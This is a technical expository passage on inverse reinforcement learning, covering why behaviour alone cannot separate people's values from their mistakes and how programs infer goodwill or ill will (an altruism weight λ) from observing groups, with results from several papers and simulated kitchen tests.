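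Any explanation that reproduces π must contain roughly as much information as π. Each of these adds only a line or two of code, so its complexity is within a small constant of the minimum.

The same trick works on sensible explanations. For any planner p, define its opposite by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so an agent that maximises R behaves exactly like one that minimises −R. Adding two minus signs turns one explanation into the other, so their complexity is nearly the same, and we can't use Occam's razor to choose between them.

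Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation a thoughtful person would accept is more complex than the silly ones. It has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to include a judgement about which choices count as biased. These judgements differ between cultures, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is right, a program that follows Occam's razor will select a silly explanation over the true one.

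The argument depends on the programming language. A language could encode the true explanation as a single 0 and make all the others very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which operations such as putting a minus sign in front of a function take little code. This requirement seems fair, though nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable language.

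A better objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they include beliefs about what counts as roughly rational. One example is that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite. This modest assumption rules out the exact mirror image, but it doesn't determine which particular choices were mistakes.

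### Identical records, opposite motives

Suppose Ann harms Bob at every opportunity, by cutting down his roses and reporting him to the council. If she wants Bob to suffer and is good at getting what she wants, her reward is minus his welfare. If she wants him to flourish but always chooses the worst possible way to help, her reward is his welfare. By the minus-sign argument, Ann acts the same way in every situation in both cases, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether she is malicious and competent or kind and always mistaken.

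This undermines the filters for ill will, because a machine can't set negative values of λ to zero if it can't determine the sign of λ. A machine that mistakes a kind Ann for a cruel one will ignore her goodwill, which may do little harm if it still gives weight to Bob's welfare. Mistaking a cruel Ann for a kind one is less serious, because the machine will then help Bob. The worst case is a machine that serves only Ann, because if it mistakes her love for Bob for ill will, it will hurt him on her behalf.

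The exact mirror image is rather artificial. Most malicious people also look after themselves, so reversing all their wants gives someone who hopes to be poor and ill but keeps failing. A more believable Ann runs her own life well and is wrong only about Bob, perhaps because she thinks roses give him hay fever. The first theorem guarantees that some planner fits her too. An observer could tell her that Bob has no hay fever and see whether she stops. If she carries on, malice becomes more likely, but only if kind people respond to such news, which is another assumption about the planner. It is also difficult to tell self-interest from goodwill, even in someone who never errs.

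### Which wrong assumptions do harm

In practice, programs avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming a particular link between wants and behaviour, usually the noisy-choice model. This assumption is always wrong to some degree, and Skalse and Abate work out which errors matter. Let f be the link the program assumes, g the true link, and R* the person's true reward function. The program observes the behaviour g(R*) and, given unlimited data, finds a reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). The difference between f and g is harmless if R_h still leads to the right decisions.

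For a program that assumes noisy choice, the results are as follows:

| What the program gets wrong | Sure to find the best policy? | Sure to rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of errors, though the best action is still the most frequent | Yes | No |
| The pattern of errors, and the best action is not the most frequent | No | No |
| The discount rate | No | No |
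| What the person's actions lead to | No | No |

The second row allows a person's errors to follow almost any pattern, as long as in every situation the person takes the best action more often than any other and has some chance of taking every action. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that a program that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any misspecification.

The first row doesn't conflict with the finding that overestimating β is particularly harmful, because the two results concern different tasks. The first row assumes unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function, so a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the inferred rewards without changing any ranking. A wrong β can lead the program to the wrong hypothesis when it has only a few observations and a short list of hypotheses, as in the example of the coffee drinker who once made tea.

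Stretching also matters when a program adds up several people's rewards. Suppose Ann and Bob each value their favourite drink 1 unit above the alternative, but Ann chooses more consistently (β = 2) than Bob (β = 1). She picks her favourite 88% of the time, and he picks his 73% of the time. A program that assumes β = 1 for both infers a difference of 2 units for Ann and 1 for Bob. An equally weighted sum then counts her preference twice as much as his because she is more consistent.

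The kettle example shows why the discount rate matters. If Φ is raised from 20 to 200, putting the kettle on gives a reward of 180, getting the coffee gives −190, and leaving the kettle on gives −20 per step. At γ = 0.9, making coffee is worth 9 and boiling forever is worth 0, as before. At γ = 0.89, making coffee is worth 10.9 and boiling forever is worth 18.2. If the person's true discount rate is 0.89 and the program assumes 0.9, it can infer a reward function that fits their coffee-making perfectly but makes it optimal, at their true discount rate, never to make coffee.

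Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this can happen however small the error is. They use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when two functions rank all policies alike, to 1. At 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated. If the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, and actions affect what happens next, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same holds for any error about what actions lead to. Both results apply to models of perfect choice, noisy choice and most other models in use.

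They also consider small errors in the observed behaviour itself. A link f can tolerate these only if reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart:

d(R₁, R₂) > ε implies d(f(R₁), f(R₂)) > δ

No continuous link, including noisy choice, meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0, at least when the set of possible reward functions is broad enough. This is because people with weak but opposite preferences behave almost identically. With β = 1, someone who values coffee 0.001 above tea picks coffee 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time, so a tiny error in the recorded rates can reverse the inferred ranking.

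These are worst cases, and some are less alarming than they sound. Reversing the preference of someone who is almost indifferent does them almost no harm, but the distance does not reflect how much is at stake. A program designed to favour reward functions with small numbers would be unlikely to choose the one that assigns 180 to boiling a kettle. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true one. They also point to the simulations in *Human irrationality*, where wrong models of people led to large errors but better models reduced them. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but a roughly correct model may still give a roughly correct answer in a particular case.

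### Misreading ordinary behaviour

Steinhardt and Evans describe how such errors could arise in everyday data. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, a program that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, a program that doesn't account for forgetting will infer that they enjoy resetting it. When a pilot hits back by reflex after being attacked, video can't show the mental processes that determine whether the reaction reveals anything about the pilot's values.

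They also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work carries a penalty of 1 unit whenever she does it, and the reward for finishing falls very slightly each day, so a rational person would either do it on the first day or never. Alice cares about the paper but leaves it until the last day. After six days, a program that assumes noisy but otherwise rational choice assigns a very high probability to her valuing the finished paper at less than the penalty for the work. When she finally writes the paper, the program attributes her behaviour to random noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A second program allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

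Alice's case breaks the condition in the second row of the table, because on most days her most likely action is the wrong one. Testing a program's model by how well it predicts her actions won't necessarily reveal the problem. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does 99 days of boring work for the sake of a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong might do worse. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the first model would predict that the person ignores it.

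Even a theory that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly may be wrong about their values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps out of denial or because he expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations. Most people would still say that he smokes because he is addicted and that a machine shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. More data about his smoking won't settle whether he values it, so he is a realistic example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. One possible normative assumption is that choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period are better evidence of their values than other choices. Steinhardt and Evans think it is still hard to turn this assumption into a safe and workable method.

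### People who are still learning

Some mistakes go away with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding that they like thrillers. A recommendation program has to infer this person's tastes while the person is still discovering them.

One way to model such a person is as a *no-regret learner*, someone whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero. If R* is the true reward, a* the best option and a_t the choice at time t, this means that

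Σ [R*(a*) − R*(a_t)] ≤ f(T)

where the sum runs over T choices and f(T) grows more slowly than T. The program can then use a very simple rule, which is to guess that the person's favourite is whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 + f(T). With several states and a separate guess for each, it is at most |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states.

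However, a no-regret learner may reveal only a favourite. Suppose the film-watcher chooses a thriller every time. They may like only thrillers, or they may like every genre equally. Both kinds of viewer have zero regret and behave identically, so any program must be badly wrong about one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that, in the worst case, every method's total error in estimating the rewards grows in proportion to T.

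The results are better for a noisy chooser whose own estimate of the rewards, R̂_t, approaches the truth:

Σ ‖R̂_t − R*‖ ≤ f(T)

Here ‖·‖ is the largest error on any one option, and f(T) again grows more slowly than T. The program counts how often the person has chosen each option and works backwards through the noisy-choice formula, as in the example of coffee, tea and water. If f(T) is proportional to √T, then with probability 1 − ε the program's total error is at most of order

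√(T log(|A|T/ε)) + √T

where |A| is the number of options. The average error per choice therefore shrinks to zero. The count begins only once the person has tried everything at least once, and the bound is weak for options they rarely choose. Whether a similar guarantee holds for predicting the person's choice probabilities is still a conjecture.

The program has to know β, and the person's estimate has to end up correct. A kind but mistaken person will reveal their kindness if they eventually learn what helps. The model doesn't cover someone who keeps taking a useless medicine because they never discover that it doesn't work. It does cover a malicious person who is learning how to hurt others, so the program will learn what that person wants along with everyone else's tastes.

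### Narrowing the possibilities

A program doesn't have to choose one reward function. It can keep every one that fits the evidence, which researchers call the *feasible reward set*. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this with several imperfect people who share the same true reward function. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a limit ε_k on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The feasible set is then

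{r : shortfall of demonstrator k under r ≤ ε_k, for every k}

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends a fraction α of their time on situations and actions that nobody has shown before, and their declared shortfall is less than α divided by the number already shown.

Two theorems bound the remaining error, which Kim and colleagues define as the most by which the truly best policy could fall short under any reward function still in the set. By the first theorem, the error is at most

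‖d − d*‖ + ε

where d* records how often the best policy visits each situation and takes each action, d is the same record for any weighted mixture of the demonstrators, and ε is the same mixture of their declared limits. This is useful when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy.

The second theorem needs no near-perfect demonstrator. Take any reward function r̃ under which the best policy falls short by more than δ. Suppose there is always a demonstrator k, with behaviour d_k, and a reward function r′ that makes the best policy optimal, such that

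(r̃ − r′) · (d* − d_k) > 0, and k's shortfall under r′ lies between ε_k − δ and ε_k

Then the error is at most δ. Under r′, demonstrator k is just within the declared limit, but under r̃ they exceed it, so the program can discard r̃. Finitely many demonstrators are enough to rule out every bad r̃ in this way.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the best policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one noisy-choice model to all the data, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because most of the examples showed people walking past useful portals. In a test with a small language model, each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool and gave wrong answers with the other four. The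 learned scores favoured the correct answer over a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% credited for giving every answer the same score.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from their mistakes, so the declared limits have to supply that information. If a demonstrator might be a kind person who always errs, an honest limit is so loose that it excludes almost no reward functions. If someone wrongly declares a malicious person or a saboteur to be nearly perfect, the program may discard the true reward function and can't recover it, because later data only shrink the set of candidates. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tuning them by trial, and they call for a more principled method.

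The set always contains a reward function that gives everything the same value, however good the data are. To choose a more useful one, Kim and colleagues look for the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse. This also requires information from outside the demonstrations.

The machine may still have to act before it has narrowed the set very far. Most programs pick one reward function from the set, more or less arbitrarily, and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action x whose worst possible loss is smallest:

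choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

Suppose the owner wants either coffee or tea, but the machine doesn't know which. Bringing the wrong drink gives a loss of 6, and bringing both gives a loss of 1 for the wasted effort. Bringing both therefore minimises the worst-case loss. This minimum also measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task. If it is too large, the machine should gather more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

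Applied to the two Anns, the cautious rule avoids the worst outcome but can't recover the missing sign. Suppose the feasible set contains R and −R, and the value of any policy under R can range from −m to m. A policy worth v under R has a regret of m − v if R is true and m + v if −R is true. The worst-case regret is smallest at v = 0, where it equals m and the machine neither helps nor harms. This is half of the largest possible regret, 2m, the same fraction as in Armstrong and Mindermann's bound.

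### Learning the link from labelled examples

One way to supply the sign is to show the machine cases where someone already knows what the demonstrator wanted. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on pairs of behaviour and true reward, so that it learns to infer the reward directly from the behaviour. The designers don't have to assume that demonstrators are rational, or even that they are trying to achieve the goal rather than indicate what it is.

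The main theorem is that, as the training data grow, the network's estimate converges to

E[R | observed behaviour]

the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is given the behaviour. A policy that is best for this average also achieves the highest expected reward that the evidence allows. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer and that training finds the best fit. It also assumes that the people the machine meets later behave like those in the training data. People who change their behaviour to mislead the machine would break this last assumption.

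In simulated robot tasks, some demonstrators only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked it up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards brought the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. Inferring rewards also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was regular enough to reverse. It worked less well when the behaviour was very noisy. When the labelled examples did not cover every situation the robot might reach, the method sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit.

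A demonstrator who reliably goes to the opposite of the goal resembles a kind person who always errs, and labels let the machine learn what such a person wants. Labels don't help if the training data contain both the malicious Ann and the kind Ann, because the two behave identically. If a fraction q of the people who behave this way are malicious, with reward R, and the rest are kind, with reward −R, the average reward is qR − (1 − q)R = (2q − 1)R. At q = 0.5 this is zero. At q = 0.9 it is 0.8R, so the machine treats all of them as malicious, including the one in ten who mean well.

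The labels in these experiments came from simulators whose reward functions researchers had written. Schwarzer and colleagues say that estimating rewards from sparse annotations, stated preferences or facial expressions is an open problem. For human values, many of the labels would have to come from people's reports of their own motives, and someone who enjoys hurting a neighbour has good reason to say they were trying to help.

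## Mathematical results: telling self-interest from goodwill and ill will

A person's actions depend both on what they want for themselves and on how they feel about the people around them, so their motives can be hard to infer even if they never make mistakes. Villin and Dimitrakakis work out when a program can separate self-interest from feelings towards others by watching how the same people act around different people.

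### A weight on other people's rewards

In their model, each member i of a group of n people has an *intrinsic reward* r_i, which covers only that person's own welfare. What the person acts on is an *effective reward*:

R_i = r_i + (λ_i ÷ (n − 1)) × the sum of everyone else's intrinsic rewards

As before, λ multiplies the average of the others' rewards, so λ = 0 means self-interest and λ = 1 means equal concern. At λ = −1, a person values lowering the others' average reward by one unit as much as gaining one unit themselves.

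Some familiar games are special cases. If everyone has λ = −1, the effective rewards add up to zero, as in chess. If everyone has λ = n − 1, they all pursue the group's total reward and act as a team. Most human interactions fall elsewhere on the scale.

Suppose that someone has three options, each of which also affects one other person:

| Option | Chooser gets | Other person gets | Worth to the chooser |
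|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 + 5λ |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 5 | −5 | 5 − 5λ |

A beats B only if λ is above 0.2, and C beats B only if λ is below −0.2. A program given these payoffs could therefore learn a good deal about λ from a few choices.

A person's own rewards are usually unknown to the learner. Suppose Ann has λ = 0.5, so that A, B and C are worth 7.5, 6 and 2.5 to her. Dana is self-interested, but she enjoys A more than Ann does, and her own rewards from the three options are also 7.5, 6 and 2.5. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, both women pick A 81% of the time, and an observer can't tell them apart however often they choose with this partner. Ill will is just as easy to confuse with taste, because someone with λ = −0.5 values C at 7.5, and so might a self-interested person who likes C.

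Suppose each of them now has a new partner, who gains nothing from A but is otherwise like the old one. A is now worth only 5 to Ann, who picks it 26% of the time, while Dana still picks it 81% of the time. An observer who starts at even odds can raise the probability of goodwill to 80% after seeing one choice of B.

A program can also avoid the problem by assuming that it already knows what people want for themselves. *SocialTraj* (2025) does this for traffic by fixing a reward function for driving in advance and using IRL to infer only the driver's *social value orientation*, an angle that sets the balance between their own interests and other people's. If the assumed reward function is wrong, the program may infer that a driver who likes long gaps between cars is considerate.

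### Helpers and hinderers in a maze

Cognitive scientists had already used a positive or negative weight on another's reward to model how people judge motives. In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, made short videos of a large figure and a small one moving around a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small figure was trying to reach one of them. The large figure might want the flower or the tree for itself, or it might want to help or hinder the small one, in which case its reward was

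ρ × the small figure's expected reward − the cost of its own moves

with ρ positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. A program inferred both figures' goals from their movements, using the noisy-choice formula and Bayes' rule. Nobody told it what the small figure wanted.

Twenty adults judged the large figure's goal in 96 clips from 24 scenarios. Their judgements correlated at 0.83 with the program's and at 0.77 with those of a rival model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. The gap was much wider for judgements of whether the large figure was helping or hindering, with correlations of 0.73 for the program and 0.44 for the cue model. Distances and movements are a poor guide to this because the same shove can help or hinder, depending on where the small figure wanted to go. The cue model's correlation with people's judgements dropped to 0.42 when Ullman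 and colleagues fitted it to scenes in which no boulder moved and tested it on scenes in which one did.

By the end of the full videos, the program and the participants agreed on the most likely goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios, but they sometimes disagreed earlier. In one clip, the large figure pushes the small one a step towards a flower that is already close. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but the program did not, because the large figure could have saved itself the effort. People also often help with attempts they expect to fail, which the model doesn't capture.

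The maze is easier than Ann's case because the large figure has only four possible goals and never mixes selfish and social ones. In a later model, from *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021), agents also estimate each other's social goals, so one can take account of another's goodwill or hostility. Physical details matter too. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) finds that a model that reduces motion to simple relations, such as whether two things are touching, does poorly at distinguishing cooperation from opposition when two agents handle the same object.

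### What one group reveals, and what several reveal

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove their results for games that unfold over many steps. Each person's intrinsic reward depends on the state and on their own action, so Ann affects Bob by changing the state he finds himself in. They assume that the group is in a *quantal response equilibrium*, which means that everyone follows the noisy-choice formula given how the others actually behave. The program has the complete policies and knows β, which is the same for everyone. The results are as follows:

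| What the program observes | Does it know λ? | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| One group | Yes | Each person's intrinsic reward, up to potential shaping |
| One person in two sufficiently different groups | Yes | That person's intrinsic reward, up to a shift in each state that is the same for every action (or up to one constant, if their λ is 0) |
| Everyone in two sufficiently different groups | Yes | Everyone's intrinsic reward, up to a constant |
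| Everyone in two sufficiently different groups | No | Everyone's λ exactly, and everyone's intrinsic reward up to a constant |

In one group, the ambiguity is the same as in ordinary IRL, even if the program is given everyone's exact level of kindness. If the groups vary enough, not knowing λ adds no ambiguity.

"Sufficiently different" refers to a *rank condition*. An action's consequences depend on what the person's partners do. For example, leaving a pan in the sink can lead to a clean kitchen with one partner and a dirty one with another. The program can try to explain the same behaviour with different rewards by changing its estimate of how much the person values each state. The rank condition holds if the only such change that fits every action in both groups is adding the same constant to all the values. In matrix terms, there are 2|S| values, one for each state in each group, and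 the equations have rank 2|S| − 1. The condition fails if the partners in both groups behave identically.

A few groups can meet this condition. If there is one more person than a group can hold, three groups that each leave out just one person, different each time, are enough for everyone to appear at least twice. With three people who work in pairs, these are the three possible pairs.

The proof for unknown λ shows that no other change can make up for an error in Ann's λ. Suppose the program estimates her λ as 1 when it is really 0.5. Changing how much she values each state can't make up for the error, because the rank condition allows those values to change only by a constant. Changing her own reward can't either, because the correction that works with one group of partners fails with the other. If Bob's rewards were half as large, a λ of 1 would have the same effect on Ann as 0.5 does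 now, but Bob would then behave differently from how he is observed to behave.

This last step relies on knowing β. If the program assumes half of Bob's true β, it will infer rewards twice their true size, and Ann's λ will look half as large as it is. The sign of λ will still be correct, so the program would recognise goodwill or ill will but misjudge its strength. The argument also assumes that the partners' welfare varies, since Ann can't show how she feels about people whose welfare never changes.

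*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also gives a rank condition, for two-player zero-sum games. Exactly one reward function fits the players' behaviour if and only if the equilibrium meets this condition. In these games one player's gain is by definition the other's loss, so there is no λ to infer.

### Two ways to make the inference

In practice, nobody has complete policies, and the rank condition is hard to check. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore offer two Bayesian methods, which start with a probability for every combination of rewards and altruism levels and update these probabilities with records from several groups.

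The *direct reward posterior* (DRP) takes a candidate set of rewards, altruism levels and β, computes the resulting equilibrium, and calculates how likely the recorded actions would be in that equilibrium. Computing equilibria is slow. The method also assumes that each set of rewards has only one equilibrium, which is true only when choices are noisy enough. For example, if two people choose between two cafés and each gets a reward of 1 for meeting and 0 for missing each other, there are three equilibria once β is above 2.

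The *policy-oriented reward posterior* (PORP) splits the work in two. It first estimates how each person behaves, without asking why. It then scores each candidate by how far that behaviour falls short of what the candidate's rewards would recommend:

probability of a candidate ∝ prior probability × exp(−c × gap)

where c reflects how close to optimal the program expects people to be. One version of the gap is the most that anyone could gain by changing their policy alone. The other, the *policy stability gap*, compares each person's behaviour with the noisy-choice response to what the others are doing, and takes the largest difference. This is much quicker, because the program never has to solve for an equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis present PORP as free of assumptions about how people choose, but the policy stability gap still uses the noisy-choice formula as its standard. They acknowledge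 that neither gap may capture the ways in which real people are irrational.

### Tests on random games and hostile chefs

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four simulated agents, with altruism levels from −5 to 5, played in all four possible groups of three. On a scale where 1 is the error of random guessing, PORP with the policy stability gap had an error of 0.024 in estimating λ, compared with 0.040 for DRP. PORP took about six minutes and DRP took more than an hour and a half.

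Two existing methods, which Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to the altruism model, did far worse. Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning (MAMQL) had an error of 0.855, and Multi-Agent Adversarial IRL had an error of 3.313, well above that of random guessing. Both were given the true β and the same total number of demonstrations as the new methods, but from only one group. When PORP was also limited to one group, its error rose to 0.352, while DRP's rose only to 0.059. Using several groups therefore explains much of PORP's success, but not all of the new methods' advantage.

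In a second set of games, with four players from a pool of six, five groups were enough to reduce the ambiguity substantially. Adding more groups involved a trade-off, because the total number of demonstrations was fixed and each group therefore had fewer. The methods performed poorly when the agents were either very random or almost perfectly consistent. When the program started with almost no assumptions about the rewards, its estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses.

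The other test was a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Two of three chefs worked each shift, making and delivering tomato soup. One got a reward for cooking, one for delivering and one for both. Their altruism levels were between −0.25 and 0, so most of them were slightly hostile, and a hostile chef could do things like block the cooking pot. After the program had watched the chefs, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one of them with an AI partner. They set its altruism level to various values and compared it with an ideal partner that knew everyone's true rewards. Lower errors are better:

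| Method | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Difference from ideal partner's behaviour | Error in human chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, three pairs of chefs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

The "human" chef was also simulated. Behavioural cloning came closer to the ideal partner's behaviour than MAMQL did, but it was worst for the other chef's welfare. A clone of a slightly hostile chef stays slightly hostile, whatever level of altruism the designer wants.

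These results are good evidence that the methods work when the model is right. All the demonstrators were simulated agents that followed the noisy-choice formula exactly and had a single fixed λ, so the tests don't show how well the methods would work on people.

### How an intended helper can do harm

MAMQL lost accuracy in the kitchen, and as its intended altruism rose, the other chef's welfare did not improve and in some cases fell.

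The three options show how this can happen. Suppose Ann now has λ = −0.5 and likes to see Bob lose. C is worth 7.5 to her and B is worth 6, although her own rewards are only 5 from C and 6 from B. A program that hasn't separated the two will record 7.5 as her own reward from C. Suppose a machine then chooses between B and C on her behalf, and B also saves the machine one unit of effort. It will choose C when

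λ_machine × (7.5 − 6) > 1

which means when its own altruism level is above about 0.67. A machine that cares only slightly about Ann leaves her with B. A more altruistic one gives her C, which lowers her own reward from 6 to 5 and costs Bob 5. The designer who tried to make the machine kinder has made both of them worse off.

Ann might say she wanted C, and whether a machine should count that wish is the same question that ill will raises. In the kitchen, Villin and Dimitrakakis measured only the chefs' own rewards. By that measure, separate estimates show that B is better for Ann, and a machine that uses them will choose B at any positive level of altruism.

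Separate estimates also let the designer build the machine's objective from scratch. A machine that takes over from chef 1 and works with chef 2 maximises

estimated reward of chef 1 + λ_machine × estimated reward of chef 2

The chefs' own altruism levels don't appear in this formula. With PORP, the AI partner stayed close to the ideal one across the whole range of altruism, even though it had learned only from chefs with no goodwill towards each other. This illustrates Russell's claim on a small scale, since the machine learned what hostile people want without adopting their hostility. But the designer chose the value of λ_machine and could have made it negative, as in some of the kitchen tests. Accurate estimates of what someone wants are just as useful for sabotaging that person as for helping them.

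### People who misjudge each other

The model assumes that people know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and they need the assumption because people would otherwise change their behaviour as they learned more about each other. It also excludes misjudging what others want, which is one of the most common kinds of mistake.

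Suppose Ann is kind, with λ = 0.5, but has Bob's tastes backwards. She thinks C will give him 5 and A will give him −5, so she values C at 7.5 and picks it as often as someone with λ = −0.5 who knows the truth. A program that assumes she knows what Bob wants will wrongly classify her as malicious. Observing her with new partners helps distinguish error from malice if she understands what some of them want. If she is wrong about everyone in the same way, she will look malicious in every group, and even a perfect record of her behaviour won't show that she is kind.

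Misjudgements like this are likely when people use their own tastes as a guide to others'. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) built simulated agents that do this. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards and applies the same predictions to what it sees happening to the others. In one game, some agents must lose 1 unit of reward by pulling a lever so that the rest can leave a room and gain 10. Ordinary self-interested learners never pulled it. Some of the agents that used their own rewards to judge others' reached the best possible total of 17 for a group of five, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards.

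In these main tests, all the agents wanted the same things. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a game about cleaning a river so that apples would grow, in which two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did. The self-referencing agents produced about as much as agents that saw the true rewards, and left the worst-off agent better off. Neither kind of agent gave more apples to those that valued them more. So goodwill can do a lot of good without accurate knowledge of other people's tastes, at least when the tastes differ only in strength. But suppose Ann loves coffee and, out of kindness, brings a cup every morning to Bob, who can't stand it. An observer who knows only Bob's tastes would get the sign of her λ wrong, while one who also considered what Ann would want in his place could get it right.

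People can also be wrong about each other's motives. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses the same kind of altruism weight to study the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, while someone who cooperates alone gets 0 and the other person gets 4. For a person with λ = 0.6, cooperating is better by 0.8 if the other person cooperates and worse by 0.8 if they don't, so this person should cooperate only if they think the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

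Two people with λ = 0.6 may thus settle into trusting each other or into both refusing, though their altruism is the same in either case. Hashidate proves that this can happen even when both have correct beliefs about how altruistic people generally are, as long as the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit. An observer can allow for that fear by looking at how the partner behaves, but this is harder when the fear is mistaken. If a partner would cooperate 90% of the time but the person thinks the chance is 30%, the person will refuse, and an observer who assumes the person knows the true figure will conclude that their λ is below about 0.38.

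### Different feelings towards different people

The model also gives each person the same λ towards everyone. *The pursuit of happiness* (2025) calls such attitudes generalised social preferences and distinguishes them from selective ones, which depend on who the other person is, as Ann's love for her daughter and her feud with Bob do.

The method depends heavily on this assumption because it learns about Ann by changing who she is with. Suppose A gives Bob 5 and Carl 2, and the program works out that A is worth 7.5 to Ann when she is with Bob and 6 when she is with Carl. If her λ is the same towards both men, the only solution is λ = 0.5 and an own reward of 5. If it can differ, each new partner adds an unknown λ along with the new evidence, and more than one solution fits. She might get 7.5 from A herself, be indifferent to Bob, and dislike Carl with λ = −0.75. Or she might get 6 from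 A, have λ = 0.3 towards Bob, and be indifferent to Carl.

One remedy is to watch Ann when nobody else has anything at stake, which shows her own rewards regardless of how she feels about other people. The program can then work out her attitude to each partner. This is feasible for tastes in coffee, but less so for goals that always involve others, such as winning an argument.

A program could also use what it knows about relationships. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) argues that observers need to work out whether two people are connected, how much one values the other's welfare, and what expectations they share about acting together. It also identifies a dimension from formality to intimacy that can't be reduced to connection or concern. A nurse who is brisk with patients and playful with a brother may care a great deal about all of them, but a program that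 can adjust only λ might mistake the briskness for a lack of concern.

### Motives and interests that overlap

λ may stand for several motives, even towards one person. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) gives separate weights to a person's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind and being ahead. Suppose someone puts no weight on the other person's payoff but loses 0.25 for every unit by which they are ahead. A is worth 5 to them, B is worth 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, and C is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so they pick A. If the other person gains nothing from A, its worth falls to 3.75 and they switch to B. A kind person would make the same choice in both cases.

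The change of partner that separated Ann from Dana therefore doesn't distinguish goodwill from a dislike of being ahead. An option that gives the chooser 5 and the other person 12 would better distinguish them, because a kind person prefers it to A, while someone who dislikes being behind as well as ahead prefers A. Stanley and colleagues vary the payoffs at random because a narrow set of choices can make different motives look the same.

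A related difficulty appears when a program tries to learn people's values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a person's value system as a set of weights on named values. The program first learns what each value means in practice from experts' ratings of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then uses IRL to infer the weights from a person's behaviour. In a simulated fire, the program recovered almost exactly the weights on professionalism and "proximity" (saving as many lives as possible at all costs).

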